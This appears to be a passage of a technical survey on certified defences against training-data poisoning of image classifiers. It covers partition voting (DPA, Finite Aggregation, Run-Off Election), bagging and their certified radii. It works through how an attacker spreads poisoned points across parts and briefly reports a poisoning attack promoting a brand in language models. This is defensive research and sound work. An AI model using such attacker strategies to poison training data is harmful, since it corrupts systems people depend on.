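At a budget of 10, certified accuracy rises from 47.05% to 51.13%. The largest attack size at which half the test set is safe rises from below 10 to at least 10, although the classifier is the same. The number of correct predictions that an attacker could overturn falls by 17.8%, compared with 25.0% at a budget of 5. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit at larger budgets to the rapid growth in the number of possible attacks, which makes it more likely that some attack hits most of the vulnerable predictions at once.

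Their tables also list "collective robustness", which counts unchanged predictions whether they are right or wrong. The grouped calculation gives 5,912 at a budget of 10, and mistaking this for certified accuracy would overstate the result by eight percentage points.

A collective certificate gives a higher number, but it guarantees only that at least 5,113 of the images stay correct. It doesn't identify which ones, so it can't assure a person about any one decision. Rezaei and colleagues make this distinction between Chen and colleagues' work and their own. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) makes the same distinction for classifiers that label the nodes of a network. Its collective certificate assumes the attacker must choose one set of false labels for all test nodes, while its ordinary certificate treats each node independently.

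### When the training set may already be poisoned

Chen and colleagues ran all their experiments on clean data and describe this as common practice for certified defences. A published curve therefore shows how much accuracy would be guaranteed to remain if someone were to change up to *r* training points in clean MNIST or CIFAR-10.

A developer who suspects an attack has a training set that may already be poisoned, and no clean version of it. Drews and colleagues define robustness relative to the set the developer has. In their example, the developer suspects that an attacker contributed ten training points but does not know which ones. If removing any ten points leaves the prediction for a test image unchanged, the data without the attacker's points would have given the same prediction, so it doesn't matter whether the attack happened. For one image of a 7 in MNIST 1/7, their tool proved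 this for up to 192 suspect points in 90 seconds. Checking it by brute force would require training on about 10⁴³² different sets.

A certificate computed from the poisoned set must cover the reverse of the attacker's changes. If the attacker could only insert points, the developer needs a certificate against deletions, since deleting the inserted points recovers the clean set. The symmetric difference is the same in both directions, as Wang, Levine and Feizi note in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022).

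However, an attack can reduce the radius that the developer finds. Suppose that an image has an exact radius of 12 on clean data, measured in symmetric difference, and the attacker makes five changes. The prediction stays the same, and any training set within seven changes of the poisoned one is within 12 of the clean one. The developer therefore finds a radius of at least 7 on the poisoned data, which is enough to confirm that an attack of size five did not alter the prediction. If the clean radius had been 8, the prediction would still not have changed, but the developer might have found a radius of only 3 and been unable to confirm this.

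A prediction with a certified radius of at least 2*r* on clean data is sure to be confirmable after an attack of size *r*. The curve at 2*r* therefore gives the share of predictions that are correct and sure to be confirmable after the attack. In the ten-image example, an attack of size 3 leaves at least 60% of the predictions correct, but only 50% are sure to be confirmable.

The certified accuracy curve does not show how many poisoned points the training set contains. If the attacker made more changes than the developer assumed, a wrong prediction can have a large certified radius. The developer has to base the assumed limit on knowledge of how the data were collected.

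For backdoors, Jia, Liu and colleagues computed certified accuracy on test images with a white square pasted into the bottom right corner, and the results were close to those for clean test images. The square has little effect on a classifier that never learned to associate it with a class. This evaluation covers only that trigger. A certificate for every possible trigger would also have to hold for any change the attacker makes to the test image within some limit.

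### The constant classifier

A classifier that ignores its training data and always predicts the same class has an infinite certified radius on every image, because no amount of poisoning can change its prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw its accuracy as a dotted reference line, at about 50% for two classes and 10% for the ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10.

Certified accuracy below 10% is of little use on CIFAR-10, because a program that labels every picture "frog" has a certified accuracy of 10% at any number of label flips. One CIFAR-10 classifier has a certified accuracy of 50% at 175 label flips and stays above 10% up to 427 flips, after which the "frog" program does better.

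The constant classifier makes the median certified radius especially misleading on a two-class task. Of the 2,163 test images in MNIST 1/7, 1,135 are 1s, so a classifier that always answers "1" is right 52.5% of the time and has an infinite median certified radius, which no real defence can match. A median for MNIST 1/7 is therefore meaningful only when reported with the clean accuracy.

### Comparing one curve with another

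Wang et al. and Rezaei et al. report the same measure under the name "certified fraction", the share of test images that the classifier provably gets right within the budget.

Most defences have a setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness, and the best value depends on the attack size. Rezaei and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' defence on CIFAR-10 at two settings. When each base model was trained on about a fiftieth of the training set, certified accuracy was 48.85% for 10 poisoned points and 19.90% for 20. When each was trained on about a 250th, it was 46.52% and 37.56%. Reporting the best result for each attack size would give 48.85% and 37.56%, but no single classifier achieved both. The developer has to choose a setting before training, usually without knowing how large the attack will be. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting a separate curve for each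 setting.

Their plots show certified lower bounds on accuracy for the defence, but the curve for an ordinary, undefended network comes from actual attacks and is an upper bound. On MNIST 1/7, the undefended network does worse than chance once the attacker has flipped 4% of the labels, while the defended one is guaranteed at least 75% accuracy. The comparison is fair because a better attack would only widen the gap. Comparing two certified curves is less conclusive, because the lower one may only reflect a weaker proof.

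### Sampling error from the test set

For the 10,000 images in a test set, a deterministic certified accuracy is an exact count. (Certificates that rely on random sampling also have a small probability of being wrong.) Most readers, though, take the figure as an estimate for new images of the same kind, and another 10,000 images would give a slightly different result. The standard error of a share *p* measured on *N* images is

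√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

When certified accuracy is near 50%, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images and 1.1 points for the 2,163 images of MNIST 1/7. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the interval around 50% on MNIST 1/7 runs from about 48% to 52%. When certified accuracy is near 95%, the standard errors shrink to about 0.2 and 0.5 points.

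Some published improvements are smaller than this. Rezaei and colleagues modified an existing defence, which raised its certified accuracy on MNIST from 92.75% to 92.80% at a budget of 100, a difference of five test images. At a budget of 500, the same modification raised it from 31.97% to 36.76%, a difference of 479 images. They omit error bars because retraining made a negligible difference, but retraining shows only how much results vary between training runs, not how much they depend on the choice of test images.

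Comparing two defences on the same images requires a slightly different calculation, because only the images that exactly one defence certifies affect the difference between them. If there are 200 such images, the standard error of the difference is about √200, or 14 images, so a lead of five would be well within chance. A lead of 479 is far too large for sampling error to explain, however many images the defences disagree on.

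## Splitting the training set and taking a vote

Many of the certified accuracies quoted so far come from defences that divide the training set among many base models and let them vote. Each training example influences only a small share of the votes, so an attacker needs many poisoned points to overturn a wide voting margin. The simplest of these is Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), by Levine and Feizi. Later methods mostly change which data each model receives or how the votes are counted.

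### Deep Partition Aggregation step by step

The developer chooses *k*, the number of parts, and assigns each training example to a part using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a number. Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values of the image, divide the sum by *k* and take the remainder. With *k* = 1,200, an image whose pixel values sum to 25,000 goes into part 1,000.

The part to which a training example is assigned must depend only on the example itself. If the developer instead assigned images to parts in turn, adding one image at the front would move every later image into a different part, and a single poisoned point could affect all the base models.

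Next, the developer trains one neural network on each part, sorting the images and fixing the random seed to make training repeatable. Levine and Feizi use each part's number as the seed for its network, because networks with different seeds make less similar mistakes. On MNIST with 1,200 parts, giving every network the same seed lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 95.85% to 95.33%.

Preprocessing can also leak information between parts. Levine and Feizi started from published training code that rescaled pixel values with constants computed on the whole training set, even when it trained on a small subset. One poisoned image would then slightly shift the inputs of every base model, and the guarantee would fail, so they computed the constants separately for each part.

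To classify a test image, the developer runs all *k* networks on it and outputs the class with the most votes. A tie goes to the class with the smaller class number.

### From votes to a certified radius

Let *T* be the clean training set and *U* a poisoned one, with at most *r* examples in their symmetric difference. Each inserted or deleted example belongs to exactly one part, so at most *r* parts differ between *T* and *U*. Training on the other parts produces the same networks, which cast the same votes, so at most *r* votes can change.

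Write *n*_c for the number of votes for the winning class *c*, and *n*_c′ for the votes of some other class *c*′. The most damaging change to a single vote moves it from *c* to *c*′, which narrows the vote gap by two. After *r* such changes, *c* still wins against *c*′ if

*n*_c − *r* ≥ *n*_c′ + *r* + **1**[*c*′ < *c*].

The last term is 1 when *c*′ has the smaller class number and would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. Solving for *r*, and requiring the condition for every rival class, gives the certified radius:

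*r* = ⌊(*n*_c − max(*n*_c′ + **1**[*c*′ < *c*])) / 2⌋,

where the maximum runs over all classes other than *c*, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose an MNIST ensemble with *k* = 1,200 gives a test image 900 votes for "1", 100 for "7" and 25 for each of the other eight digits. The gap between first and second place is 800, and "1" wins a tie against "7", so the radius is 400. With 400 poisoned points, the attacker can at best tie the two digits at 500 votes each, which leaves the answer at "1", but one more poisoned point could change it.

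If the image had 900 votes for "7" and 100 for "1", a tie between the two labels would go to "1", so the radius would be ⌊(900 − 101)/2⌋ = 399.

To reach this worst case, the attacker must place each of the 400 poisoned points in a different part and change a network's vote with each one. An attacker who knows the hash function can easily place the points, since changing the brightness of a few pixels moves an image to another part. Changing a network's vote with one image out of about 50 is much harder.

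### Results for different numbers of parts

Levine and Feizi trained a small convolutional network, Network-in-Network, on each part. The last column below is *k*/2, the largest radius the formula can give, which occurs when the vote is unanimous.

| Dataset | Parts *k* | Images per part (average) | Mean accuracy of a base model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius | Ceiling *k*/2 |
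|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none | 500 |

The vote is far more accurate than the individual base models. On MNIST with 3,000 parts, a typical base model gets about half the test images wrong, but the wrong votes on an image are spread over the nine other digits, so the correct digit can win with well under half of the votes.

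Accuracy is still lower than with ordinary training. The vote with 1,200 parts misclassifies about 4% of the MNIST test images, and the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 70.16%, is well below even Krizhevsky's early baselines.

A larger *k* raises the ceiling on the certified radius but leaves each base model with less training data. Weaker base models disagree more, so the vote gap shrinks as a share of all votes. On MNIST, going from 1,200 to 3,000 parts raises the ceiling by 900 but the median radius by only 61, from 448 to 509. A median radius of 448 means that the winner leads by at least 896 of 1,200 votes (75%) on half of the test images. A median radius of 509 requires a lead of only 1,018 of 3,000 votes (34%).

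On CIFAR-10, the accuracy lost by using more parts outweighs the increase in the maximum possible radius. With 250 parts, the median radius is 5 out of a possible 125, and with 1,000 parts there is no median radius.

The best *k* depends on the attack size, so the median alone isn't enough to choose it. On CIFAR-10, 50 parts do slightly better than 250 at a radius of 10 but cannot certify anything beyond 25, while 250 parts still certify 18.99% of the test images at a radius of 40. Using 50 parts therefore suits a developer who expects a handful of poisoned points, and using 250 suits one who fears several dozen, although it lowers clean accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

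### How many parts the data can support

The useful number of parts depends on how much data a base model needs. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) estimate the largest number of base models that preserves accuracy by dividing the size of the training set by the number of examples needed to learn the task. If a network needed 1,000 pictures to do acceptably on CIFAR-10, the 50,000 training pictures would support about 50 parts. They tested the estimate on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels (1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes) and found it a practical guide.

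The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes this same ratio as the limit for any defence. If the conjecture is true and DPA's base models learn from as few examples as possible, DPA comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness. The way to strengthen the defence would then be to use base models that need less data and keep the same voting scheme.

Wang, Levine and Feizi tried this by changing only the data augmentation, the transformed copies of training images that developers add to enlarge a small dataset. In the *Lethal Dose Conjecture* experiments, better augmentation doubled DPA's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the German traffic sign dataset, without lowering accuracy. A constant factor can hide large differences in practice, but these gains are large compared with most of those from better voting methods.

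### Finite Aggregation: overlapping parts

DPA's certificate is based on the worst case, in which every poisoned point turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up. Finite Aggregation, by Wang and colleagues, reduces the damage in that case by using each example to train several base models.

The method has a second setting, *d*, and is identical to DPA when *d* = 1. The developer hashes the training set into *kd* parts and trains *kd* base models, each on *d* parts, with every part used to train *d* models. Each base model trains on as much data as it would in DPA with the same *k*. For MNIST with *k* = 1,200 and *d* = 32, there are 38,400 parts, which average fewer than two images each, and 38,400 models, which each train on about 50 images.

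One poisoned point now affects *d* votes out of *kd*, the same 1/*k* share as before. The benefit comes from those *d* models usually disagreeing. Poisoning a model that already votes for the runner-up cannot narrow the gap, and poisoning one that votes for a third class can narrow it by only one vote instead of two.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a cat. In DPA with six base models, three vote "cat", one votes "dog", one "deer" and one "bird". One poisoned point can turn a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which creates a tie at two votes each. With twelve models, the same proportions give six votes for "cat" and two for each of the others, and each part of the training set goes to two neighbouring models. If no two neighbours both vote "cat", one poisoned point can turn at most one "cat" vote and one other vote into "dog", so "cat" still wins by five votes to four.

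The general certificate works the same way. For a given rival class *c*′, the developer computes the most damage that poisoning each part could do, by adding up over the *d* models that use it:

- 2 for each model that votes for the winner *c*,
- 1 for each model that votes for a third class,
- 0 for each model that already votes for *c*′.

The developer then sorts the parts by damage. An attack of size *r* can do at most the sum of the *r* largest damage values. The prediction cannot change to *c*′ as long as this sum is at most *n*_c − *n*_c′ − **1**[*c*′ < *c*], and the certified radius is the largest *r* that meets this condition for every rival class.

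On MNIST with *k* = 1,200 and *d* = 32, this finer calculation raised the radius for 58% of the test images, by an average of 18 for those images. On CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50 and the same *d*, it raised the radius for 38% of the images, by an average of 1.2. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

Finite Aggregation's gains shrink as the radius approaches its maximum, which is still *k*/2. An image can only have a radius close to 600 if almost all of the models agree, and then almost every poisoned point can take a vote from the winning class in every model it affects. At a radius of 500 on MNIST, Finite Aggregation with *d* = 32 certifies 31.09% of the images, slightly fewer than DPA's 32.42%.

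At 600 poisoned points, or 1% of the training set, its certified accuracy is zero. This result reflects the limits of the proof method more than any known danger. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) compares it with the strongest attack on overall accuracy at the time, which used a budget of 3% and lowered the accuracy of an undefended MNIST network from over 99% to about 90%.

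### Run-Off Election: a second vote between the top two

In the MNIST example with 900 and 100 votes, the 200 models that voted for other digits don't help protect the prediction. Run-Off Election, by Rezaei and colleagues, uses them. It needs no extra training and works with the base models of either DPA or Finite Aggregation.

The first round is the usual vote, but it only selects the top two classes. In the second round, every base model votes for whichever of those two it scored higher. A neural network computes a score for each class before it outputs the highest-scoring one, so a model that first voted "4" can still choose between "1" and "7".

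If 150 of the 200 remaining models prefer "1" and 50 prefer "7", the second round ends 1,050 to 150, and the gap grows from 800 to 900.

The certificate has to cover more than this gap, because the attacker can now interfere in either round. One strategy is to keep "1" out of the second round, which requires two other digits to overtake it in the first. Each poisoned point can move one vote from "1" to one of the two rivals, which narrows one gap by two and the other by one. The easiest rivals to promote are "7", which trails by 800, and any one of the digits that trail by 875. The attacker needs 559 poisoned points for both to overtake "1". Rezaei and colleagues compute the minimum number with dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the solutions for smaller gaps.

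The attacker can instead let "1" reach the second round and beat it there. Beating it with "7" takes 451 poisoned points, since the gap is 900 and a tie goes to "1". The attacker could also replace "7" with a third digit, say "4". Then "4" must overtake "7" in the first round, which takes few poisoned points, and beat "1" in a direct vote. Rezaei and colleagues take the larger of the numbers of points needed for these two steps, because the same poisoned points might serve both purposes.

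If every other digit does worse than "7" in a direct vote against "1", the smallest successful attack needs at least 451 poisoned points, so the certified radius is 450, compared with 400 under the ordinary vote.

This gain depends on the scores being informative. The second choice of a model that misclassified the image may be little better than a guess, and Rezaei and colleagues report slightly lower clean accuracy in some settings. Like Finite Aggregation, the method cannot certify a radius above about *k*/2, because the second round still has only *k* votes when it uses DPA's models.

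### Comparing methods that train the same number of models

Finite Aggregation trains *d* times as many networks as DPA, so comparing the two at the same *k* gives Finite Aggregation far more computation. For a fairer comparison, Rezaei and colleagues also tested a boosted version of DPA, suggested by an anonymous reviewer. It trains *d* networks with different seeds on each part of the training set and averages their scores to produce one vote per part. One poisoned point still affects only one of the *k* votes, so DPA's certificate applies unchanged, but the votes are less noisy.

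For a given *k*, the base models all have the same architecture and train on about the same number of images, so the number of models is a good measure of training compute. The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST for *k* = 1,200, and *d* = 16 for methods that use *d*. The columns are certified radii, measured in symmetric difference.

| Method | Models trained | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
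| DPA | 1,200 | 92.11% | 86.45% | 77.12% | 61.78% | 32.42% |
| DPA + Run-Off Election | 1,200 | 92.38% | 87.46% | 79.43% | 65.42% | 37.15% |
| Finite Aggregation | 19,200 | 92.75% | 87.89% | 78.91% | 62.42% | 31.97% |
| Finite Aggregation + Run-Off Election | 19,200 | 92.80% | 88.09% | 80.26% | 65.31% | 36.76% |
| Boosted DPA | 19,200 | 92.55% | 87.99% | 80.23% | 67.25% | 41.32% |
| Boosted DPA + Run-Off Election | 19,200 | 92.70% | 88.41% | 81.75% | 69.67% | 44.81% |

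The corresponding results on CIFAR-10 are for *k* = 50, again with *d* = 16.

| Method | Models trained | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
| DPA + Run-Off Election | 50 | 59.80% | 49.09% | 36.04% | 21.30% |
| Finite Aggregation | 800 | 60.55% | 48.85% | 34.61% | 19.90% |
| Finite Aggregation + Run-Off Election | 800 | 61.71% | 51.18% | 37.12% | 22.08% |
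| Boosted DPA | 800 | 61.00% | 50.94% | 39.29% | 25.97% |
| Boosted DPA + Run-Off Election | 800 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 41.51% | 27.47% |

At a radius of 10 on CIFAR-10, Finite Aggregation gains 2.41 points of certified accuracy over DPA by training 16 times as many models. The run-off gains 2.65 points using DPA's own 50 models. Training noise doesn't explain a gain of that size, since certified accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points when Rezaei and colleagues repeated the training 16 times.

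When the methods use the same number of models, much of the apparent advantage of overlapping parts disappears. Boosted DPA does better than Finite Aggregation at every radius in the CIFAR-10 table and at every radius except 100 on MNIST. But on CIFAR-10 with *k* = 250 and 4,000 models each, Finite Aggregation leads 37.56% to 36.41% at a radius of 20 and trails 15.79% to 16.55% at a radius of 50. Extra models seem to help, and whether to use them for overlap or for averaging seems to depend on the setting.

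Rezaei and colleagues' result for boosted DPA on CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50 and *d* = 32 deserves caution. They report a certified accuracy of 46.95% at a radius of 20, up from 25.97% with *d* = 16. Elsewhere in their results, doubling the number of networks per part changes certified accuracy by less than one point. Averaging more networks therefore seems unlikely to have produced the 21-point jump, and a difference in how the networks were trained would be a more natural explanation. The paper's largest advertised improvement over Finite Aggregation, about 27 points, comes from this setting.

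Training and prediction take considerable computation even on small images. For CIFAR-10 with *k* = 250, training took about 3 hours on one graphics card for DPA with the run-off and 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with *d* = 16. The developer must also run every network on each test image, which means 19,200 networks for the larger MNIST ensembles.

Smaller base models can offset some of this. Wang and Feizi note that a model trained on a fraction of the data hardly needs the full architecture. The computation in most networks grows with the square of the layers' width, so *k* networks with their width divided by √*k* should need about as much computation as one full-width network. On the shrunken ImageNet, 16 narrow networks together took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network on all the data. Classifying the 50,000 validation images was slower, at 78 to 119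 seconds instead of about 14, because the final layer for 1,000 classes doesn't shrink as fast.

An ensemble of 16 classifiers can certify robustness to at most eight poisoned points in a training set of 1.28 million. At this scale, a scheme that needs only a practical amount of compute certifies very little unless the task allows the training set to be split into many more parts.

### Looking inside the base models

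*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) still named DPA, Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election as the state of the art against general poisoning. Its method, EnsembleCert, covers only label flips, but it drops the assumption that one poisoned point controls a base model's vote.

For each base model and each class, EnsembleCert works out how many labels in that model's part the attacker would have to flip to make the model vote for that class. It then finds the set of votes that would change the result with the fewest flips. Suppose that ten base models vote eight to two, that ties go to the winner, and that changing any one model's vote takes at least 50 flips. DPA's formula gives a radius of 3, because the attacker has to change four votes. Those changes take at least 200 flips, so the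 radius is at least 199 and is no longer limited to *k*/2.

On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified a median of 219 label flips with the training set split into 10 parts and 173 with 1,000 parts, a difference of 26.5%. On MNIST, the median was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. When the parts are very small, a single flip often changes a base model's vote, and the new certificate then gives the same result as the old one. The researchers conclude that strong guarantees may not require very large ensembles.

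These medians cover only correctly classified images, so they are higher than medians over the whole test set. Even so, 219 is below the 392 label flips that Levine and Feizi certified on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts and different base models. The 26.5% therefore measures the effect of using fewer parts with one type of heavily regularised model, and it isn't a new record. The calculations are also exact only for idealised networks of infinite width, and are approximate for real ones.

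Extending this to inserted images would require bounding how much an arbitrary new image can change a trained network, which is much harder than counting flips.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies data splitting to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and runs into the same limit. When the attacker may alter both labels and connections, the data support only about ten parts, and almost no certified accuracy remains against even one change.

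*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies this voting method to language models and also tests it against an attack far too large for any certificate to cover. The attack poisoned 10% of the training data to promote a chosen subject. When the subject was Starbucks, the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single model and 1.56% of the time against a vote among 20 models.

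## Voting over random subsamples and random labels

Deep Partition Aggregation uses a fixed rule to assign each training example to exactly one base model. Two other defences randomise the training data instead. Bagging (bootstrap aggregating) trains each base model on a random subsample of the training set. Label-noise smoothing takes a vote over classifiers trained on all the images but with randomly altered labels. Both derive a certified radius from the winning class's lead in the vote, but the certificate depends on the average vote shares under the random procedure, which a limited number of trained models can only estimate.

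### Bagging

Researchers proposed bagging as a defence against poisoning as early as 2011, but without a proof. Jia and colleagues supplied one in 2020. The developer chooses a subsample size *k* (in Deep Partition Aggregation, *k* was the number of parts). For each of *N* base models, the developer draws *k* examples at random, with replacement, from the *n* training examples and trains the model on them. The ensemble predicts the class that receives the most votes.

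With 60,000 MNIST images, *k* = 100 and *N* = 1,000, the developer makes 100,000 draws. Each image is drawn fewer than two times on average, and about 19% of the images are not used to train any base model.

If an attacker modifies only a few training examples, most subsamples will contain none of them. When *r* of the *n* examples are modified, one draw avoids them with probability 1 − *r*/*n*, and a subsample of *k* draws avoids them with probability (1 − *r*/*n*)^*k*. For 100 modified MNIST images and *k* = 100, this probability is 84.6%, so 15.4% of the base models are trained on any modified images.

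The proof applies to an idealised vote over all *n*^*k* possible subsamples (more than 10⁴⁷⁷ in this example). The vote share of a class is the probability that a base model trained on a random subsample predicts that class. The base models can be of any type, and their training may also be random.

### Three radii from the same vote

Let *g* be the vote gap between the winner and the runner-up, as a share of all votes. The certified radius depends on how the attacker may change the training set.

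| Attack | Certified radius | For *n* = 60,000, *k* = 100, *g* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Modify examples | ⌈*n*(1 − (1 − *g*/2)^(1/*k*)) − 1⌉ | 305 |
| Delete examples | ⌈*n*(1 − (1 − *g*)^(1/*k*)) − 1⌉ | 957 |
| Insert examples | ⌈*n*((1 + *g*)^(1/*k*) − 1) − 1⌉ | 353 |

The brackets mean rounding up. The table leaves out two tiny rounding terms from the original formulas.

Each formula comes from counting the subsamples that the attack affects. Suppose that the winner has 90% of the votes and the runner-up 10%.

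In the worst case, an attacker who modifies examples switches every affected subsample's vote from the winner to the runner-up. Each switch closes the gap by two votes, so the winner is safe while the share of affected subsamples stays below 40%. That share is 39.9% with 305 modified images and passes 40% with 306.

Deleting examples removes subsamples from the vote without creating new ones. The attacker can take votes from the winner but not add any to the runner-up, so must eliminate 80% of the original subsamples to force a tie at 10% each. That takes more than three times as many poisoned points.

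After an insertion, every original subsample is still possible and its vote is unchanged, but there are also new subsamples that contain inserted points. In the worst case, all the new subsamples vote for the runner-up. The winner stays ahead as long as there are fewer than 80 new subsamples for every 100 original ones.

Against an attacker who can combine all three changes, the radius is also 305 in the count that Jia and colleagues use.

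Even a unanimous vote (*g* = 1) has a limited radius. The winner is safe against modification only while fewer than half of the subsamples contain poisoned images, which for *k* = 100 means at most 414 modified images. The limit is roughly 0.69*n*/*k*, so halving the subsample size about doubles it.

Deep Partition Aggregation with 600 parts also trains each base model on about 100 MNIST images. With the same gap of 80 points, its radius would be 240 insertions or deletions, or 120 modifications. Its proof must cover the case where the attacker puts each poisoned point in a different part. Under random sampling, the attacker cannot spread the poison so evenly, so some subsamples receive several poisoned points, which do no more harm in the proof than one.

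Jia and colleagues also prove that this radius is the largest that can be certified without assumptions about the base models. For any larger attack, they construct a learning algorithm that gives the same vote shares on clean data but lets the attack tie or overturn the vote. The algorithm is designed for the proof, so a vote among ordinary neural networks may well survive much larger attacks.

### Estimating the vote shares

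Training all 10⁴⁷⁷ models is impossible, so the developer trains *N* of them and treats their votes as a random sample. If 900 of 1,000 models vote "7", the share among all 10⁴⁷⁷ is probably near 90%, but a certificate requires a value that this share is very unlikely to fall below.

Jia and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are calculated directly from the probabilities of repeated coin tosses. If the winner receives 900 of 1,000 votes, the lower bound on its share is the share at which 900 or more votes would occur with only a small, chosen probability. They calculate an upper bound for the runner-up in a similar way, and the difference between the two bounds replaces *g* in the formulas. If the bounds overlap, the classifier abstains.

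The failure probability chosen for each bound has to be very small because the same *N* models are used for all the test images. Jia and colleagues allow a total failure probability α = 0.001 and divide it equally among the *e* test images and, for each image, among the *c* classes. For MNIST or CIFAR-10, with ten classes and 10,000 test images, each bound's failure probability is at most α/(*c*·*e*) = 10⁻⁸. The chance that any of the 10,000 certificates is wrong is then at most 0.1%.

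Under this rule, a unanimous sample does not establish a unanimous vote. If the true share of the winner is *p*, all *N* models agree with probability *p*^*N*. Setting this equal to α/(*c*·*e*) gives the highest lower bound that any image can have:

(α/(*c*·*e*))^(1/*N*).

The table shows what this does to the largest possible radius against modifications on MNIST, again with *k* = 100.

| Base models *N* | Highest lower bound on the winner's share | Largest certified radius |
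|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.2% | 241 |
| 1,000 | 98.2% | 393 |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 412 |
| no limit | 100% | 414 |

With 1,000 models, the ceiling lowers the largest possible certificate by only 21 poisoned points. Dividing the failure probability α among the test images accounts for about half of this reduction, since the certificate could reach 403 points if only one image were certified. The bound depends on the logarithm of α, which fits the finding of Jia and colleagues that certified accuracy is relatively insensitive to α.

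Images with a less decisive vote lose more. When 900 of 1,000 models vote for the winner and the other 100 all vote for the same rival, the lower bound on the winner's share is about 84% and the upper bound on the rival's share is about 16%. The gap shrinks from 80 points to 68, and the radius against modifications falls from 305 to about 245.

This approach also requires that the attacker not know the random draws in advance. An attacker who knew which images would go into each subsample could poison the images that appear most often, and the 1,000 trained models would no longer be a fair sample of the idealised vote. Deep Partition Aggregation does not have this weakness, because its proof applies to the actual networks the developer trains.

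### Results for bagging on MNIST and CIFAR-10

With *k* = 100 and *N* = 1,000, Jia and colleagues certify 91.1% of the MNIST test images against 100 poisoned points. To be certified at this attack size, an image must be classified correctly with a gap of more than 30.7 percentage points between the two bounds.

At the comparable symmetric difference of 200, Deep Partition Aggregation with 1,200 parts certifies 86.45%, and the best of its later variants certifies 88.41%. Bagging's lead is hard to interpret because each of its base models trained on 100 images instead of about 50, and Jia and colleagues also enlarged the subsamples with transformed copies of the images. A symmetric difference of 200 is also a stronger guarantee than bagging's, since it covers 200 insertions.

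For CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues used subsamples of *k* = 500 images by default. A larger *k* gave higher accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy then fell faster as the attack grew, because larger subsamples are more likely to contain poison. With *k* = 500 and 1,000 models, the formulas limit the radius for any CIFAR-10 image to at most 65, even if all the models agree.

Transfer learning loosens the constraint. Jia and colleagues used Inception-v3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, to turn each CIFAR-10 picture into a list of features. The base models then only had to learn how the features relate to the ten classes, and 100 pictures were enough for that. Certified accuracy rose significantly, and the ceiling at this subsample size is 327 instead of 65. The certificate does not cover the pretrained network's training data, so the guarantee holds only if nobody poisoned that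 network.

### Other ways to draw the subsamples

Chen and colleagues (2020) generalise the proof to other sampling schemes. They add the probability that a subsample of the clean training set contains an example the attacker removed or changed to the probability that a subsample of the poisoned set contains a new example. If the two sets differ in size, the second probability needs rescaling. The prediction is safe if the vote gap is at least as large as the sum.

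Chen and colleagues apply the rule to three schemes. The first is bagging, as described above. The second draws examples without replacement, so none appears twice in a subsample. The third, binomial selection, includes each training example independently with probability *k*/*n*, so the subsample size varies. For the MNIST example with a gap of 0.8, the radii are 305, 305 and 306. The differences are slightly larger for small training sets and tiny subsamples, where binomial selection does best, but they found almost no difference between the schemes on full MNIST and CIFAR-10.

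They also describe their certificate for ordinary bagging as tighter than the earlier one. It is, but the difference has no practical effect. The new certificate only drops the two rounding terms, each smaller than 1/*n*^*k*. For MNIST with *k* = 100, each term is less than 10⁻⁴⁷⁷ of the vote.

Their changes to training seem more useful. A small subsample is often unbalanced. For example, a given digit is missing from about 4% of random subsamples of 30 MNIST images. A base model tends to predict the most frequent class in its subsample. That class varies between subsamples, so the models disagree and the vote gap narrows. Chen and colleagues therefore give the rarer classes more weight during training.

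They also designed a two-stage classifier for an attacker who can tamper only with certain classes. In their MNIST experiment, only the 9s were suspect. Each base model classified an image as a 9 or as one of the other digits, and a single shared classifier, trained on the clean digits, then identified which of the other digits it was. The shared classifier was 99.1% accurate, and poisoning could not affect it. The base models had only two classes to distinguish, and were more than 95% accurate with just ten suspect examples each. Certified accuracy was higher than with ordinary training at every attack size.

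### Adding noise to the images

Like other proofs based on voting, the one for bagging gives the same guarantee whether the attacker can replace a picture entirely or only alter it slightly. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine subsampling with random noise on the pixels, which can reduce the effect of small changes. Without the noise, their method gives exactly the certificate of Jia and colleagues for attacks that replace examples.

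Suppose that the attacker can move each poisoned image by a straight-line distance of at most ε, and that the developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Noisy versions of the clean image and the poisoned one then overlap. If a subsample contains *s* poisoned images, the attack can change the probability of any vote by at most

2Φ(ε√*s* / 2σ) − 1,

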